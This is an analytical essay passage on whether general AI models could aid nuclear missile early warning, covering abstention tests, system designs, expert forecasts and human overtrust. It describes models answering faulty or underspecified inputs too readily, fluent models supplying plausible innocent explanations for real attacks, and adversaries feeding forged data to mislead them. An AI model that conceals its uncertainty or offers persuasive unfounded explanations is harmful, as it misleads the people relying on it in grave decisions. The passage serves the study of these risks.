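Models have the same difficulty with images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 on questions about images and documents, and none closed even half the gap to expert level. That level is an estimate, because nobody measured how well experts do on the same questions.

Models may answer too readily out of habit, which developers can change. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a defensive prompt raised the rate at which two robot-control models declined faulty instructions, from 12 to 82 per cent in one and from 19 to 92 per cent in the other. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports gains from training, using a prompt that tells the model to stop as soon as it finds that information is missing. These are large effects for simple measures. But a warning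 model that declined to label any track would be useless, so the better test is Wilcox and Liu's, which also counts how often a model declines when it should have answered.

### Detector reports or raw data

How much of this matters for missile warning depends partly on where engineers put the general model. They can have it read the reports of specialised detectors. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) does this for satellite surveillance, using a model to interpret detections from many observations over time. Engineers can instead train the model directly on sensor data. The same paper describes one such model, SARCLIP, which learned from a large collection of radar images paired with text.

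| | Reads detector reports | Trained on sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Can combine tracks with launch notices, space weather and news | Can use faint details that a detector would discard |
| Main weakness | Inherits the detectors' errors | Needs many examples from each sensor |
| Effect of a new weapon | The detector may mislabel the track or drop it | The model may misread it, since its training data contain nothing similar |

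A model that works from a detector's reports can't recover information the detector leaves out. Suppose a detector passes on 95 per cent of familiar missiles but only 60 per cent of gliders, and discards the rest as false tracks. Even a perfect reasoner behind it would miss 40 per cent of the gliders. If the detector passed on a missile track labelled as a satellite launch, the reasoner might correct the label because the launch came from a missile field. But it couldn't recover a slight change in brightness that the detector had averaged away.

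Training on raw data removes that limit but makes the shortage of recordings a problem again. The thermal and radar tests suggest that general models interpret data from an unfamiliar sensor well only after training on it. A general model might need fewer examples than a narrow one because it starts with more knowledge. But training on the archive would also lead it to expect almost every track to be harmless, and that expectation could outweigh anything it had read about war.

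Engineers could combine the designs by letting a general model read the reports and request the original measurements for any track it flagged as unusual. That would work only if the detectors kept the tracks they rejected. The model would also have to decide whether to proceed when two sources disagree, the situation that models had the most trouble with in *AgentAbstain*.

Long reasoning takes time, too. The Defense Innovation Unit wants new data on the display within five seconds. A general model that needed two minutes could still be useful if the first alert went out without waiting for it, since leaders might have 15 minutes to decide. But if the missile's flight time were only four minutes, the model would take up half of it.

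### Explanations that reasoning can supply

General reasoning could help most by suggesting explanations that the designers didn't build in, and it could do so without a recording of a similar event. In 1960, a model that knew the radar's location and the time could have calculated that the moon was rising in front of it. In 1995, a model with access to Norway's messages could have searched them for an announced launch and found the notice that never reached the Russian crews.

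General reasoning could also help when a satellite goes silent, because the cause may be a solar storm. A general model could suggest that cause, look up solar storm measurements and adjust the fault rate, which would be better than treating every silence alike.

However, a fluent model can find an innocent explanation for almost anything. Suppose it finds a plausible one for 90 of 100 false alarms, but also for 60 of 100 real attacks. Such an explanation is then only 1.5 times as likely to turn up in a false alarm as in a real attack, so finding one should reduce the odds of an attack by a third. A crew that treated the explanation as conclusive would dismiss 60 of the 100 real attacks. The model must also find evidence that would be unlikely under the rival explanation, and an opponent can make such evidence scarce by attacking during a storm or issuing a false launch notice.

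Giving a model more kinds of information also gives an opponent more ways to deceive it. A forged news report might mislead a general model that reads the news, but not a classifier that receives only infrared data. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use faked recordings of leaders, or disinformation written by language models, to manipulate the indicators that governments watch for signs of war. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar prediction by Edward Geist of the research organisation RAND, who expects that putting false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting such data.

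Sensor data cannot answer some questions, such as which warhead a DF-26 is carrying, however well a model reasons. A good model can still report that the data are insufficient and identify which later observation might help. For a possible orbital weapon, that would be a braking burn over the South Pacific, and operators could point a sensor there in time. The tests of abstention suggest that current models still do not reliably report when the data are insufficient.

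A more capable model should make fewer errors caused by overlooking a hypothesis or leaving a message unread. But it can't supply information that the sensors didn't collect, and no one has publicly tested whether it would recognise a new weapon in sensor data.

### What analysts expect

Shaw and colleagues at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Interviewees often named better warning as one of the main benefits of AI. They expected more sensors and faster data fusion to reduce false warnings and give leaders more certainty in a crisis, and some also hoped for insight into an adversary's intentions. Shaw and colleagues present these as a range of individual views, not a consensus.

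They also acknowledge that, because nobody has ever used nuclear weapons on a large scale, the expected benefits would require synthetic data. One interviewee urged great care in creating and checking it. Elsewhere they list hypersonic missiles and suborbital bombardment among the developments that could change what an attack looks like to a warning system. The optimistic forecast therefore depends on synthetic data for the events that are hardest to simulate.

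They propose to correct errors in individual models by having several different models vote. If three models are each wrong once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if one case in 200 misleads all three, perhaps because they learned from the same public texts and the same simulator, the majority will be wrong at least 50 times in 10,000. A new weapon could well mislead all three, since none of them would have trained on it.

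Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he expects brittleness to persist for now. He judges even advanced reasoning models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. He wrote that in September 2025, a year before Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so his view of the models may need updating. His other main argument is that no model or simulation can capture the whole system of nuclear command during a real crisis, and that still holds for stronger AI models.

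Both sides grant that AI could help, and both worry about how to check it. They disagree mostly about how much confidence to place in a system whose wartime performance nobody can measure beforehand. A good result on a fair test with withheld weapons and damaged sensors would favour the optimists, and a poor one would favour Shanahan, but no result from such a test of a general model is public.

Human crews haven't experienced a nuclear attack either. They learn from exercises, peacetime launches and regional wars, so it would be unfair to reject a machine merely for lacking experience that nobody has. Stanislav Petrov had never observed an American first strike when the Soviet warning system reported five missiles in 1983. By his later account, he doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. His general reasoning made up for his missing experience, but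 it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles on Moscow's command centres.

A crew and a model might make up for each other's mistakes if the crew keeps thinking for itself. Shanahan notes that people tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are stressed and short of time. If operators catch nine in ten of a model's errors when they check its work, but have time in a crisis to check only three outputs in ten, they will catch 27 per cent of the errors. Fluent explanations from the model could lower that figure further, because a wrong answer with a good explanation is harder to doubt than a bare number.
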